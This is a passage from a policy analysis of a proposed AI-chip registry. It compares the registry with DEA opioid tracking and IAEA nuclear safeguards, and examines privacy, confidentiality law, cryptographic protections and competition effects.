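Better data would not have been enough, because the DEA already knew that opioid production was rising. It sets a yearly limit on how much oxycodone companies may make, and the 2013 limit was more than four times the 2002 limit. It made its first large cut, of 25 per cent, in 2017.

The agency also used its fastest penalty, the immediate suspension order, less and less. These orders stop a company, pharmacy or doctor from handling controlled drugs while a case is decided. DEA issued 59 in the 2011 fiscal year, 14 in 2013 and 5 in 2015. The number fell partly because the earlier figures included a big campaign against pain clinics in Florida. DEA also said that prescriptions had declined and that some suspects were under criminal investigation, which an order might have disrupted.

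A court case probably contributed too. In February 2012 a judge temporarily blocked an order against Cardinal Health, one of the largest distributors, because he couldn't tell from DEA's evidence how the company posed an imminent threat. DEA showed him more evidence later that month and won. But according to one DEA manager, the agency then began to use such orders less. Its investigators and lawyers also got on so badly that field staff became reluctant to bring cases.

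DEA could still use a slower procedure, an order to show cause, but the target may keep trading until the agency makes a final decision. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the agency took an average of 302 days to decide after receiving a judge's recommendation. A chip registry would need a faster procedure, because the machines in the Malaysian smuggling case left within weeks.

ARCOS collected detailed records from a small number of companies, but that alone did not produce timely enforcement. It may still have prevented some diversion, though nobody knows how much. The slow enforcement suggests that a government should plan how it will respond to suspicious entries before it spends much money on collecting entries.

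The records were more useful years later, in court. Thousands of cities and counties sued opioid makers and distributors, and a federal judge in Ohio ordered DEA to give the plaintiffs ARCOS data. Their lawyers could then show how many pills each company had sent to each county. In 2022 the three largest distributors and the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson completed a settlement worth up to $26 billion.

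WTTW News' *Watchdog Finds DEA was ‘Slow to Respond’ to Opioid Epidemic* (2019) noted that findings by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General could support the opioid companies' claim that the government shared the blame. The office's report was later a trial exhibit in San Francisco's lawsuit against Purdue Pharma and other companies. A chip seller accused of supplying smugglers could likewise argue that the government had received its reports and done nothing.

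Chip records might well help prosecutors too, and a seller that expects its reports to be used in court has a reason to be careful. But a settlement would repair less of the harm than it does in drug cases, where it can pay for addiction treatment, because no payment can undo a training run.

### Counting plutonium and counting chips

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. IAEA (2022) describes three layers of accounting. A plant's operator measures its material and keeps the records. A national or regional authority checks the operator and sends reports to the IAEA. The IAEA compares these reports with the plant's records and sends inspectors to take their own measurements.

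Each plant consists of one or more "material balance areas", with boundaries where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves. At intervals the operator takes stock and compares the result with the books:

Unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

"Shipments" here includes other recorded removals, such as measured waste. The next table shows the calculation for an imaginary plant that makes plutonium fuel and for the cloud company in the earlier examples. The company starts with 10,000 H100s, buys 2,000, sells 3,000, and reports 40 lost and 20 destroyed.

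| | Plutonium plant | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 kg | 10,000 chips |
| Receipts | + 800 kg | + 2,000 chips |
| Shipments and other removals | − 780 kg | − 3,060 chips |
| Stock according to the books | 220 kg | 8,940 chips |
| Closing stock, as measured or counted | 215 kg | 8,910 chips |
| Unaccounted for | 5 kg | 30 chips |

The 5 kilograms may not be missing. Powder sticks to pipes, and every scale has some error. For a plant of this kind, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 0.5 per cent, which is 4 kilograms on the 800 that passed through. Errors alone would produce an apparent loss of 5 kilograms or more about one time in ten. If someone had stolen 8 kilograms, the measured gap would still be 5 or less nearly a quarter of the time. Because the balance alone can't establish whether material was stolen, the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and inspections.

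The 30 missing chips are a much clearer problem. At a site that holds only separate, intact items, such as fuel assemblies in a store, the IAEA expects the balance to be exactly zero and treats any other result as a sign that something is wrong. A data centre is this kind of site. One kilogram of plutonium powder also looks like another, whereas with serial numbers the company could identify which 30 chips were missing.

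Chip factories are more like the plutonium plant, because nobody knows how many usable chips a wafer holds until after testing. Comparing memory deliveries with finished chips gives a material balance of this less exact kind, and some damaged parts will always be hard to account for.

Clerical errors could also make the chip count inaccurate. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, a registry of 20.2 million chips would contain about 20,000 errors, enough to hide two clusters of 10,000 chips each. The operator would have to correct the errors site by site.

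The balance can also be zero when material is missing. The IAEA lists ways to conceal a theft, such as overstating waste, understating receipts, or borrowing material from another plant while inspectors are present. A chip owner could do all three. If the cloud company had reported 50 chips destroyed instead of 20, its books would have balanced.

### How much is enough to matter?

Inspectors need to know how large a loss they are trying to detect. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in processing. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

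These figures depend mostly on physics. A chip registry would have to base its figure on what the chips can do, which changes as training methods improve. It would also have to define a significant quantity by both the number of chips and how long they run, because fewer chips can do the same training over a longer period. Plutonium is different, since two kilograms don't become enough for a bomb over time. If 10,000 H100s can train a model like GPT-4 in two months, then 2,500 could do it in eight, as long as no time was lost while chips waited for one another.

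The IAEA inspects nuclear material more often when a state could turn it into weapon parts faster. It estimates that a state with the necessary facilities would need 7 to 10 days to do this with plutonium metal, but one to three months with plutonium in used reactor fuel. A chip treaty could similarly set the interval between checks by the length of a forbidden training run. If the run takes two months, a yearly balance could reveal the missing chips ten months after the run ended, while a monthly balance might reveal them before it ended. Smuggled chips used to run finished models would be useful as soon as someone switched them on, so even monthly checks would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

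### Undeclared material and lost access

For a long time the IAEA concentrated on material at declared sites, but inspectors then learned that some states had undeclared material and activities elsewhere. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gave it more information and wider access. Accurate records of declared material had not revealed the sites that states left out. Likewise, even if records matched the chips at every declared data centre, they would not reveal a secret one.

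The system also depends on the state letting inspectors in. Iran restricted inspections after military attacks on the country in June 2025, and in November the IAEA reported that it urgently needed to resolve the status of Iran's enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no declared material (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats obstructed normal safeguards.

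Even then, other governments could use the earlier accounts to see what Iran had declared and what inspectors still had to find. A chip inspectorate that lost access could provide the same kind of information, though its last figures would go out of date faster because owners often replace and resell chips.

It is hard to say how well nuclear accounting works overall, because part of its purpose is deterrence, which the IAEA itself says it can't really quantify. A state that never tried to divert nuclear material may have feared detection, or it may never have wanted a bomb.

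The nuclear precedent also has a big gap, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material only in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept safeguards voluntarily. A treaty to limit AI training would need full accounts from those two countries, so it would require more of them than the nuclear system ever has.

### Where chips differ

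| | Opioid pills | Plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to count them | By the pill or package | By weight, or as sealed items | One by one, with serial numbers |
| After use | Gone | Still there, in a changed form | Still there, and ready to use again |
| Loss of value | Over a few years | Very slow | Large within a few years |
| Use from another country | No | No | Yes |
| Signs of a hidden stock | Few | Radiation and tiny traces | Heat and power use, if running |
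| Who makes them | Private firms, under yearly limits | Plants under close state control | Private firms, with output growing fast |

Chips survive being used, so an inspector can still find them months after a suspicious sale, whereas DEA can't recover a pill that someone has swallowed. Chips also matter less as they age. Like the cloud company cut off from new supply, the owner of a hidden stock would lose about nine-tenths of its share of the world's AI capacity in two years. An old gap in the registry therefore becomes less serious over time, unlike missing plutonium. But ageing also makes slow reports more harmful, because DEA's one-year wait would take up a large part of the period in which a chip matters most.

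Remote use is harder to deal with, because neither older system had to consider it. Someone who diverts plutonium or pills has to move them, but a new user can access a chip remotely without changing the count or breaking the seals, so a material balance would not reveal the change.

Hidden chips are also harder to find than hidden nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation through a container and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. An unplugged AI chip in a crate gives off nothing to distinguish it from other electronics, which makes the count at the factory even more important.

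The number of sites is another difficulty. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear sites, a little more than two per site. Checking 3,000 data centres at the same rate would take about 7,000 visits a year. Private companies would also continually open new data centres, without the lengthy state planning and licensing that usually precede a nuclear plant.

### What a chip registry could copy

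The part of nuclear accounting most worth copying is the balance, kept separately for each site. A state also can't write off used-up or diluted material on its own, because safeguards end only once the IAEA has determined that nobody can practicably use or recover it. A chip registry could likewise keep chips on the owner's books until a recycling firm or an inspector confirmed that they had been destroyed, which would stop the cloud company from writing off 30 chips it hadn't scrapped.

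Small nuclear stocks can be exempt from safeguards, but a state must bring exempt material back under safeguards if it wants to store or process that material with safeguarded material. A chip registry could similarly exempt a laboratory with 50 H100s until the laboratory connected them to a registered cluster.

Seals would be useful in storerooms, where chips can sit untouched for months. Nuclear inspectors can avoid re-measuring the fuel in a running reactor if its core has stayed under seal since their last full check, and chip inspectors could treat a sealed crate the same way. Seals would be a nuisance on working servers, because technicians would break them with every repair. Ansari argues that chip hardware should likewise aim to reveal tampering rather than make it impossible.

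The most useful idea from the US drug system may be registration before purchase. Everyone in the legal supply chain, from importers to doctors, has to register with DEA, and any transaction outside this closed system counts as diversion. If chip buyers had to open an account of the kind Jones proposes before taking delivery of a large order, selling to an unregistered company would itself be an offence, and officials would not have to prove where the chips went. But registration works only if someone checks the applicants. The inspector general found that DEA had not adequately vetted all of its new applicants, and a chip smuggler's shell company could get registered if vetting were similarly weak.

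DEA also has a simple way to help sellers notice a buyer who splits orders among suppliers. Since 2018, distributors have been able to look up how many competitors, though not which ones, sold a particular drug to a prospective customer in the previous six months (DEA, 2018). In 2025, DEA was still teaching companies to use a lookup tool for retail buyers (DEA, 2025). In the earlier example of one group that bought H100s from four sellers, the last seller could have learned that three others had supplied the group if a chip registry had offered a similar lookup and linked the group's subsidiaries.

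The drug rules on suspicious orders would need more changes. Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year, so a rule that flags orders of "unusual size" would flag almost every growing cloud company. Sellers could instead compare an order with the buyer's floor space and power supply. They should also have to report suspicious orders, with their reasons, to one office that has a deadline for answering. If the buyer could not explain the order by then, the office could pause further deliveries for a short, fixed period while it prepared evidence strong enough for court.

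## What would a registry cost in privacy and confidentiality?

A chip registry would gather information that buyers, sellers and cloud companies now mostly keep to themselves. Someone who orders a graphics card for a home computer has an interest in personal privacy. A company wants to hide its plans from competitors, a cloud customer has a contract that promises confidentiality, and a data centre owner worries about thieves and hackers. The reporting limit largely determines how serious each of these concerns is.

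### Who has something to lose

Individuals are the easiest group to protect. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card released in 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, a third of the H100's. Even if a registry counted gaming cards, a floor of eight H100s would exempt anyone with fewer than about 24 RTX 4090s. Sastry and colleagues would exclude consumer hardware, and estimate that about 1 in 400,000 chips made in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip. They also note that US businesses already have to report cash payments above $10,000 to the tax authorities. An H100 costs about three times that, so a shop that sold one for cash would have to file a form about the buyer.

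Companies have more to lose. A rival that saw an order for 10,000 H100s could work out that the buyer could train a model like GPT-4 within about two months of installing them. A landlord or electricity supplier that saw the same order might raise its price. Sastry and colleagues point out that leading AI developers increasingly keep their use of compute secret, sometimes from most of their own staff. Sastry and colleagues also worry that officials could leave the regulator for a competing firm and take what they know with them. The harm is probably greatest for start-ups and mid-sized cloud companies, because outsiders can already estimate how many chips a hyperscaler owns. A single order for 500 chips might reveal a start-up's whole plan for the year.

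Cloud customers face a similar loss, but the provider makes the report. Contracts usually let a provider disclose what the law requires, so a domestic reporting law would override most promises of confidentiality. A foreign regulator's request generally wouldn't, which matters for the Malaysian operators who have signed confidentiality agreements. Rental reports need not affect ordinary users if only very large rentals are reported. A US order would have required customer checks for training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and Sastry and colleagues calculated in 2024 that renting enough compute for such a run would cost at least $100 million.

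Site addresses could also help thieves. A single server with eight H100s contains about $250,000 worth of chips and weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so two people with a trolley could take it. A list of small server rooms would be much more useful to a burglar than a list of large data centres, which have guards and are already hard to hide because of their power lines and cooling equipment. The registry's own computers would also be a target, because a spy who broke into them could learn about every company at once.

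The next table rates these risks for three limits, applied to both purchases and rentals. The ratings are judgements based on the assumption that someone outside the registry sees the entries.

| Interest | All powerful cards | More than 8 H100s | More than 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | High: gamers and hobbyists | Low: a few wealthy enthusiasts | None |
| Company plans | High: every AI company | High: start-ups and larger companies | Moderate: companies whose size is partly public |
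| Cloud customers | High: anyone who rents a chip | Moderate: research groups and start-ups | Moderate: large developers |
| Site security | High: private homes | High: offices and small server rooms | Moderate: guarded sites |

Setting the reporting threshold at eight chips removes most of the personal privacy problem but hardly any of the commercial confidentiality problem. Most of the serious objections to a registry are therefore about business secrets and security, although people often call them privacy objections.

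### Should anyone be able to read it?

Jones would make the whole register public by default to support research and trust. Sastry and colleagues are more cautious, acknowledging that an international registry would greatly expand what governments can see. They suggest limiting it to chips, or volumes of chips, where personal privacy matters less.

The two positions are more compatible than they look, because Jones is mainly concerned with who may read the register and Sastry and colleagues with who has to be in it. Jones would also stop tracking a chip once it reached a low-risk owner, and keep only a reference such as the shop's order number. A government could adopt both ideas and publish a register of large owners only, though whether it should depends on what the register is for.

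Publishing the registry would have some value for detecting diversion. Bloomberg traced the restricted rack in the Chinese loan filing through a public warranty database, which suggests that outsiders can find cases officials have missed. But a smuggler could copy valid serial numbers from a public list onto other chips, or study which kinds of buyer the registry accepts. Letting the public search by serial number, instead of publishing the full list, would keep most of the benefit, since a journalist who has found a chip already has its number.

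Recording only large purchases would weaken enforcement more, because smugglers tend to buy through small companies. A reporting threshold of eight chips would still work fairly well. The Malaysian shell company would have needed 300 separate orders to get its 2,400 chips without a report, and a rule that added up repeat orders would have caught it much sooner.

If the aim is to know who could train the largest models, a registry can leave out small owners and lose almost no useful information. The government doesn't need to publish anything for this purpose either. Voters may reasonably want to know how much compute a few companies control, but publishing totals for the largest owners would be enough for that.

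The best argument for publishing the register applies to a treaty. An engineer at a secret data centre can report that it is missing from the register only if she can read the register. Otherwise, she might assume that her employer had declared the site. A confidential hotline could partly replace publication if inspectors checked her report against their own list, but she would have to trust them. States would probably still refuse to publish military sites, which Sastry and colleagues single out as especially sensitive.

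A government could also delay publishing entries. If the world's AI capacity keeps growing 3.3 times a year, it will be about 36 times larger after three years, and a three-year-old order for 10,000 H100s will reveal little about the buyer's current plans. Delay doesn't protect an address, because the building is still there, so the published version should leave addresses out.

None of this protects owners from the government that keeps the register. An official could use the register to find a critic's data centre and hold up its permits. Sastry and colleagues recommend limits on what regulators may request, court review, protection for whistle-blowers, internal inspectors and public reports on the regulator's work. These safeguards would give outsiders some of the assurance that Jones wants from publication, without exposing each owner.

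### What US and European law protects

US law already keeps most reports to BIS confidential. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls requires officials to withhold anything the government obtains through a licence application or a reporting requirement, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The monthly reports that began in November 2026 should be covered. A journalist who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) would probably get nothing, since FOIA exempts information that another statute protects in this way.

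The government has long treated even names as sensitive. In a case under an older export law, reproduced by Justia, the Commerce Department refused to identify the holders of export licences because their names, combined with other available information, could help competitors. The Code of Federal Regulations gives export declarations similar protection. However, a shipper that wants its name and address kept confidential in ships' outward manifests has to file a request.

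Despite this confidentiality, Congress and several other agencies may see what a company reports to BIS about its chips. Federal officials must share information relevant to export enforcement with the other agencies responsible for it. The chair or senior minority member of the relevant congressional committee can also demand a report, and the full committee can vote to disclose it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* interpreted the older law similarly, as barring disclosure to the public but not to law enforcement or intelligence agencies.

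The law could also complicate Malaysia's request for a list of chip buyers. The secretary could probably approve a confidential transfer, but if Malaysia planned to put the names in a public registry, the United States would in effect be agreeing to their publication by approving the transfer.

A register of domestic sales might not get this protection, because companies would not be reporting under export law. Unless Congress wrote a similar clause for it, the register would depend on two broader laws. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Nvidia could show that it keeps customer names private by citing its public filings, which call its largest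 customers A and B. A company that had announced its order in a press release would have a much weaker case.

The FOIA exemption lets an agency refuse a request but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal employees to reveal confidential business information without legal authority, and those who do can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. But the act is aimed at federal employees, so a non-profit that kept the registry would have to be bound by equivalent duties in its contracts or in a new law.

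The GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, covers people, not companies. A company's chip total is therefore not personal data, and the company would have to rely on other rules to keep it secret. The name of the company's beneficial owner is personal data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of beneficial owners, because it interfered too much with private life. A European chip registry could probably publish how many chips a company held, but it would have trouble publishing the name of the company's beneficial owner.

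### How the United States undid an ownership registry

The United States recently built a register of company owners and then removed almost everyone from it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. With some exceptions, it required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the requirement began on 1 January 2024 and applied to tens of millions of companies.

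Companies that existed before 2024 had until 1 January 2025 to file. Land Line's *BOI reporting* (2026) says that a federal court blocked the law on 3 December 2024, an appeals court restored it on 23 December, and another panel of the same court blocked it again three days later. In February 2025 a court revived it. A similar interruption would do lasting damage to a chip registry. At the pace of sales in late 2026, Nvidia's customers other than hyperscalers could buy about 600,000 B300s in two months, and the registry's operators would have to find those chips afterwards.

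In March 2025, the Treasury said it would stop enforcing the law against US companies. FinCEN (2025) then issued an interim rule that narrowed the definition of a "reporting company" to companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States. In *U.S. Department of the Treasury Announces Publication of Interim Final Rule* (2025), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited the need to rein in burdensome regulations for the benefit of taxpayers and small businesses, but didn't mention privacy.

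Opponents argued in court that the law violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this privacy argument on appeal in December 2025, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026), and the challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The ruling made little practical difference to US companies because the Treasury had already exempted them.

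In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information that US persons had already filed. Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October. According to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026), they allege that the exemptions removed more than 99.9 per cent of the companies that would otherwise report, and that FinCEN has no authority to delete the information, which it plans to do by February 2027. Land Line reports that, by the states' count, the number of reporting companies fell from over 32 million to under 30,000.

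The complaint about small businesses would apply less to a chip registry. With a reporting threshold of a few hundred chips, it might receive reports on several thousand first sales a year, mostly from companies that spend millions of dollars on each order. The more worrying precedent is that an agency emptied a register while the law behind it stayed in force. Congress could make that harder by specifying in the law which owners are covered and the minimum time records must be kept, instead of letting an agency choose the exemptions. A future administration could restore ownership reporting, but it would have to collect the deleted records again.

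The change also affects chip enforcement. BIS's November 2026 rule exempts American-owned buyers in five countries from licensing, so a smuggler has a reason to set up an American company. FinCEN's database might have shown who owned or controlled that company. The original law exempted many large companies, but a newly formed shell company would normally have had to report its owners.

### Publishing only totals

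The simplest technical protection is for the registry's keeper to publish only the total holdings in each country, once a year. This hides individual entries from the public, but the keeper still sees them all.

Published totals can reveal how many chips an individual owner has. If a country has two owners and the registry's keeper publishes a total of 7,000 chips, an owner with 2,000 can work out that its competitor has 5,000. Similarly, if the total rises by 10,000 in a quarter when only one new data centre opens, anyone can infer roughly how many chips it holds. Statistical offices deal with this by merging small groups, rounding figures and withholding any total that one contributor dominates. A chip registry could do the same, although Nvidia's and the hyperscalers' shares are so large that some useful figures would have to be withheld.

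Oversight also becomes weaker, because researchers can't find a false entry in a total.

### Splitting the data between keepers

A government could split the registry between two offices so that neither can read all of it. One would hold the owners' names, each with a random code. The other would hold the codes and the chips' serial numbers and locations, but no names. To identify the owner of a suspicious batch of chips, an investigator would get a warrant and take the code from the second office to the first.

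Someone who stole the second list would see 10,000 chips at an address and could often guess whose they were. Listing only the region instead of the address would help, and Scher and Thiergart note that location verification may reveal only the region anyway. The first keeper would also have to give all the subsidiaries of a group the same code, or nobody would notice if the group split its orders between them.

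Two keepers can together calculate a total that neither could work out alone. Each company uses a random number to split its chip count into two parts. The cloud company from the earlier example has 6,940 chips, and a second company has 3,000.

| | Sent to keeper A | Sent to keeper B | Actual holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 52,310 | −45,370 | 6,940 |
| Second company | 11,200 | −8,200 | 3,000 |
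| Sum | 63,510 | −53,570 | 9,940 |

Keeper A sees only random numbers, and keeper B sees only what is left after subtracting them from the holdings. When they add their two sums, they get the correct total of 9,940. A real system would use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large number, as a clock does at 12, so that neither part alone would reveal anything about the holding.

The secrecy fails if the two keepers collude. It also makes lies harder to catch, because neither keeper can tell whether 6,940 was the right number. The method would suit a country that wanted to declare its total compute, but it would be nearly useless for finding smuggled chips.

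### Sealed entries

A cryptographic commitment lets an owner fix its list of chips now and reveal it later, like leaving a sealed envelope with the inspector. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short string of fixed length. In practice, nobody can work out the input from a good hash function's output or find two inputs that give the same output.

For each chip, the owner picks a long random value *r* and calculates:

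commitment = hash(serial number, *r*)

The owner sends the commitment to the registry and keeps the serial number and *r*. At an inspection, the inspector picks some commitments at random. The owner reveals the serial number and *r* for each, and the inspector recalculates the hash. If it matches the commitment, the owner must have chosen that serial number before the inspection. The inspector then checks that the chip is there.

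The random value is essential because a 13-digit serial number has only 10 trillion possibilities, and a computer that tries 10 billion hashes a second could test them all in about 17 minutes. A 256-bit random value makes that search infeasible.

With commitments, the registry still learns how many chips an owner has declared, but it sees only the serial numbers it samples. An inspector who opens 59 entries at a site with 10,000 chips sees about 0.6 per cent of them. The chip designer already knows which serial numbers it sold to whom, so commitments mainly hide them from governments and from anyone who breaks into the registry.

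Rival states might find this useful because neither would have to hand over a full list at the start. Sastry and colleagues mention a related proposal, cryptographic escrow, which researchers designed to address North Korea's security concerns while still letting other states enforce an agreement.

Commitments make some ordinary checks much harder. An investigator who found an H100 in Shenzhen could not search the registry for its serial number, and would have to ask the chip's designer for the name of the first buyer. Two owners could also claim the same chip without the registry revealing it, because their different random values would produce different hashes. Suppose two companies each declare 10,000 chips and 1,000 chips are on both lists. If inspectors opened 59 random entries from each list, they would have only about a 3 per cent chance of seeing the same serial number twice. Visiting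 both sites on the same day would solve this. If the 1,000 shared chips were all at the first site, a random sample of 59 entries from the second company's list would almost certainly include a chip that was missing from its site.

The rules would also have to count a chip as missing if its owner couldn't open the commitment for it. Otherwise an owner could claim to have lost the random value whenever an inspector picked an entry the owner wanted to hide.

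| Method | What it hides | From whom | What oversight loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing only totals | Individual holdings and sites | The public and competitors | Outside checks of single entries |
| Separate lists of names and chips | The link between an owner and its chips | Either keeper alone, or a thief with one list | Speed, because investigators need both keepers |
| Totals from random parts | Each owner's holding | Both keepers, unless they collude | Any check on a single owner's figure |
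| Commitments | Serial numbers, until inspection | The registry and anyone who breaks into it | Searches by serial number and easy detection of duplicates |

An agency looking for smuggled chips needs searchable serial numbers and named buyers, so it would have to protect the data mostly through confidentiality law, with separate lists as an extra precaution. Cryptographic commitments are better suited to a treaty, where inspectors visit the sites anyway and neither side wants to give the other a complete list.

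## What would a registry do to competition?

Competition authorities usually want more firms in a market, but a registry is easier to run with fewer. The conflict is fairly mild among chip designers, because five more designers would mean only five more companies to audit. It is sharper among buyers. A competition authority would welcome hundreds of small cloud companies taking business from the hyperscalers, but a registry would have to identify the owner of each one and check its sites. If reporting were difficult enough to drive small companies out, the registry would help keep the market concentrated.

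### An early case for watching compute

Belfield and Hua argued in Verfassungsblog's *Compute and Antitrust* (2022) that competition authorities were neglecting compute. They pointed to the small number of suppliers at each stage of the supply chain. Their more original argument was that enforcement is easier for compute than for talent or data, because chips are physical objects that an authority can count and move. An authority would struggle to measure how much talent or useful data a company has, or to transfer either to a competitor, since engineers can resign and privacy law may forbid sharing the data.

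*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield 2023), a longer version of the article, describes two remedies. An authority could split a cloud provider into two companies with data centres of similar size and quality, or order a company to give competitors access to its chips. A registry would help with both. For example, an authority would need to know which chips are in which building to divide a cloud provider fairly.

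The 2022 article also warned that a badly structured agreement between chip companies on common security features could exclude new entrants. A registry that required every chip to have a cryptographic identity would carry the same risk. If Nvidia and AMD wrote the standard around their own chips, a new designer might have to license their technology or redesign its product. An open standard with no licence fees would avoid most of this risk.

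### The investigations of Nvidia

By late 2026, the US Department of Justice had investigated Nvidia for years without bringing an antitrust case. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October 2026, officials were asking about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether it had pressured customers. They also asked whether buying Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI. The report cautions that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to nothing.

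The Justice Department was also reviewing whether Nvidia and Groq, an AI chip start-up, had structured a deal to limit antitrust scrutiny, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by International Business Times Australia's *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%*. Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $20 billion for access to Groq's technology. Groq's chief executive moved to Nvidia, but Groq remained a separate company. In November 2026 Semafor reported an antitrust investigation focused on Nvidia but did not say what it covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. It may well be the same inquiry.

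The most relevant question for a registry is how Nvidia allocates scarce chips. Officials have considered whether it offered larger allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*, though nobody has shown in court that it did.

The clearest outcome so far came in 2022, when Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy the chip designer Arm after US, British and European authorities opposed it. China's market regulator said in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken Chinese antimonopoly law in connection with an earlier acquisition. Less than two months later, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of US chip companies as part of a trade deal.

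### What reporting costs a small buyer

Much of the cost of reporting is fixed. Whether a company owns 1,000 chips or 100,000, it needs someone who understands the rules, a system for tracking serial numbers and occasional legal advice. The next table uses an illustrative fixed cost of $200,000 a year for every buyer.

| Order | H100s at $31,000 each | One year's cost, as a share of the order | Five years' cost, as a share of the order |
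|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 16 | 40% | 200% |
| $3 million | About 97 | 6.7% | 33% |
| $30 million | About 970 | 0.67% | 3.3% |
| $3 billion | About 97,000 | 0.007% | 0.03% |

The five-year figures are the fairer comparison, because the company buys the chips once but reports on them for as long as it keeps them. If the company with the $30 million order hoped to make a $3 million profit on it over five years, reporting costs would take a third of that profit.

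The example exaggerates the difference between buyers. Nobody would spend $200,000 a year tracking 16 chips, and the largest buyer would have to spend far more than that because it has more sites and more repairs. But even at $5 million a year, its costs would be only 0.17 per cent of a $3 billion order, a quarter of the smaller company's 0.67 per cent.

Official estimates for a related US scheme are much lower. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approved status, which makes it easier for foundries to supply them. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS estimated that this would add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of paperwork, or about 19 hours each. At $200 an hour, that is less than $4,000 per company. Estimates like this usually cover the time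 spent filling in forms, and a company may spend much longer finding out what to write in them. BIS didn't analyze the effects on small firms, because the law didn't require it to for this rule.

If sellers reported instead of buyers, most of the work would fall to companies that can afford it. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this reason in January 2025 for making foundries report on the designers they supply. Only a few foundries can make the most advanced chips, so putting the duty on them kept the total burden low.

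But a seller also has fixed costs for each customer. Suppose it costs $20,000 to establish who owns a new buyer and what the buyer wants the chips for. That is 0.65 per cent of the price of an order for 100 H100s and 0.0065 per cent for an order of 10,000. When chips are scarce, the seller might stop dealing with small companies it doesn't know. Banks have closed the accounts of small money-transfer firms because checking them for money laundering cost more than the accounts earned.

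Jones's buyer accounts would help because all sellers could rely on a single check of each buyer. The buyer would still have to confirm deliveries, but could do so by approving an entry the seller had already filled in.

### Approval lists and new designers

A registry only records companies, but an approval list can keep them out of the market. The US list of approved designers, which BIS created in January 2025, initially named 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, as well as Boeing and Honeywell. Cerebras was the only start-up on the list that specialised in AI chips.

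When officials drew up the list, one factor they considered was whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips. A new designer has no such history, but it can still apply if it convinces a government committee that its plans to design chips are credible. Nvidia can support its case with purchase records.

Designers in Taiwan and certain friendly countries did not need approval at first, as long as they gave their foundry the information it had to report. Under the timetable BIS set in April 2026, that changes at the end of that year. A French start-up that applies on 1 January 2027 will keep its access for 180 days, until the end of June. If BIS hasn't decided by then, the start-up loses its status, and its foundry may need a licence to ship its chips.

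Israeli designers don't get the 180 days. Twelve days after the November 2026 rule took effect, the law firm Holland & Knight predicted that it would immediately disrupt those without approval.

Press reports give some early evidence of delays. TSMC would halt some orders for chips made with 16-nanometre or finer processes unless the customers got US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which cites unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that the company had also held back shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied. Processes of this kind are about ten years old, and designers use them for televisions and cars as well as data centres. One of Nikkei's sources predicted that the rule would hurt many Asian start-ups.

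The chip industry had complained about an earlier version of the procedure. New designers often test a design on a multi-project wafer, which several companies share to save money, and each gets a few hundred chips. In comments to BIS, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) said the January 2025 rule substantially burdened every such batch, although a few hundred prototypes were too few to support AI work. It asked BIS to exempt these batches or, failing that, to exempt up to 600 unpackaged chips or 10 wafers for each end user. The association represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, so it has an interest in weaker rules. But this exemption would help start-ups at least as much as the association's largest members, and it would barely weaken a registry.

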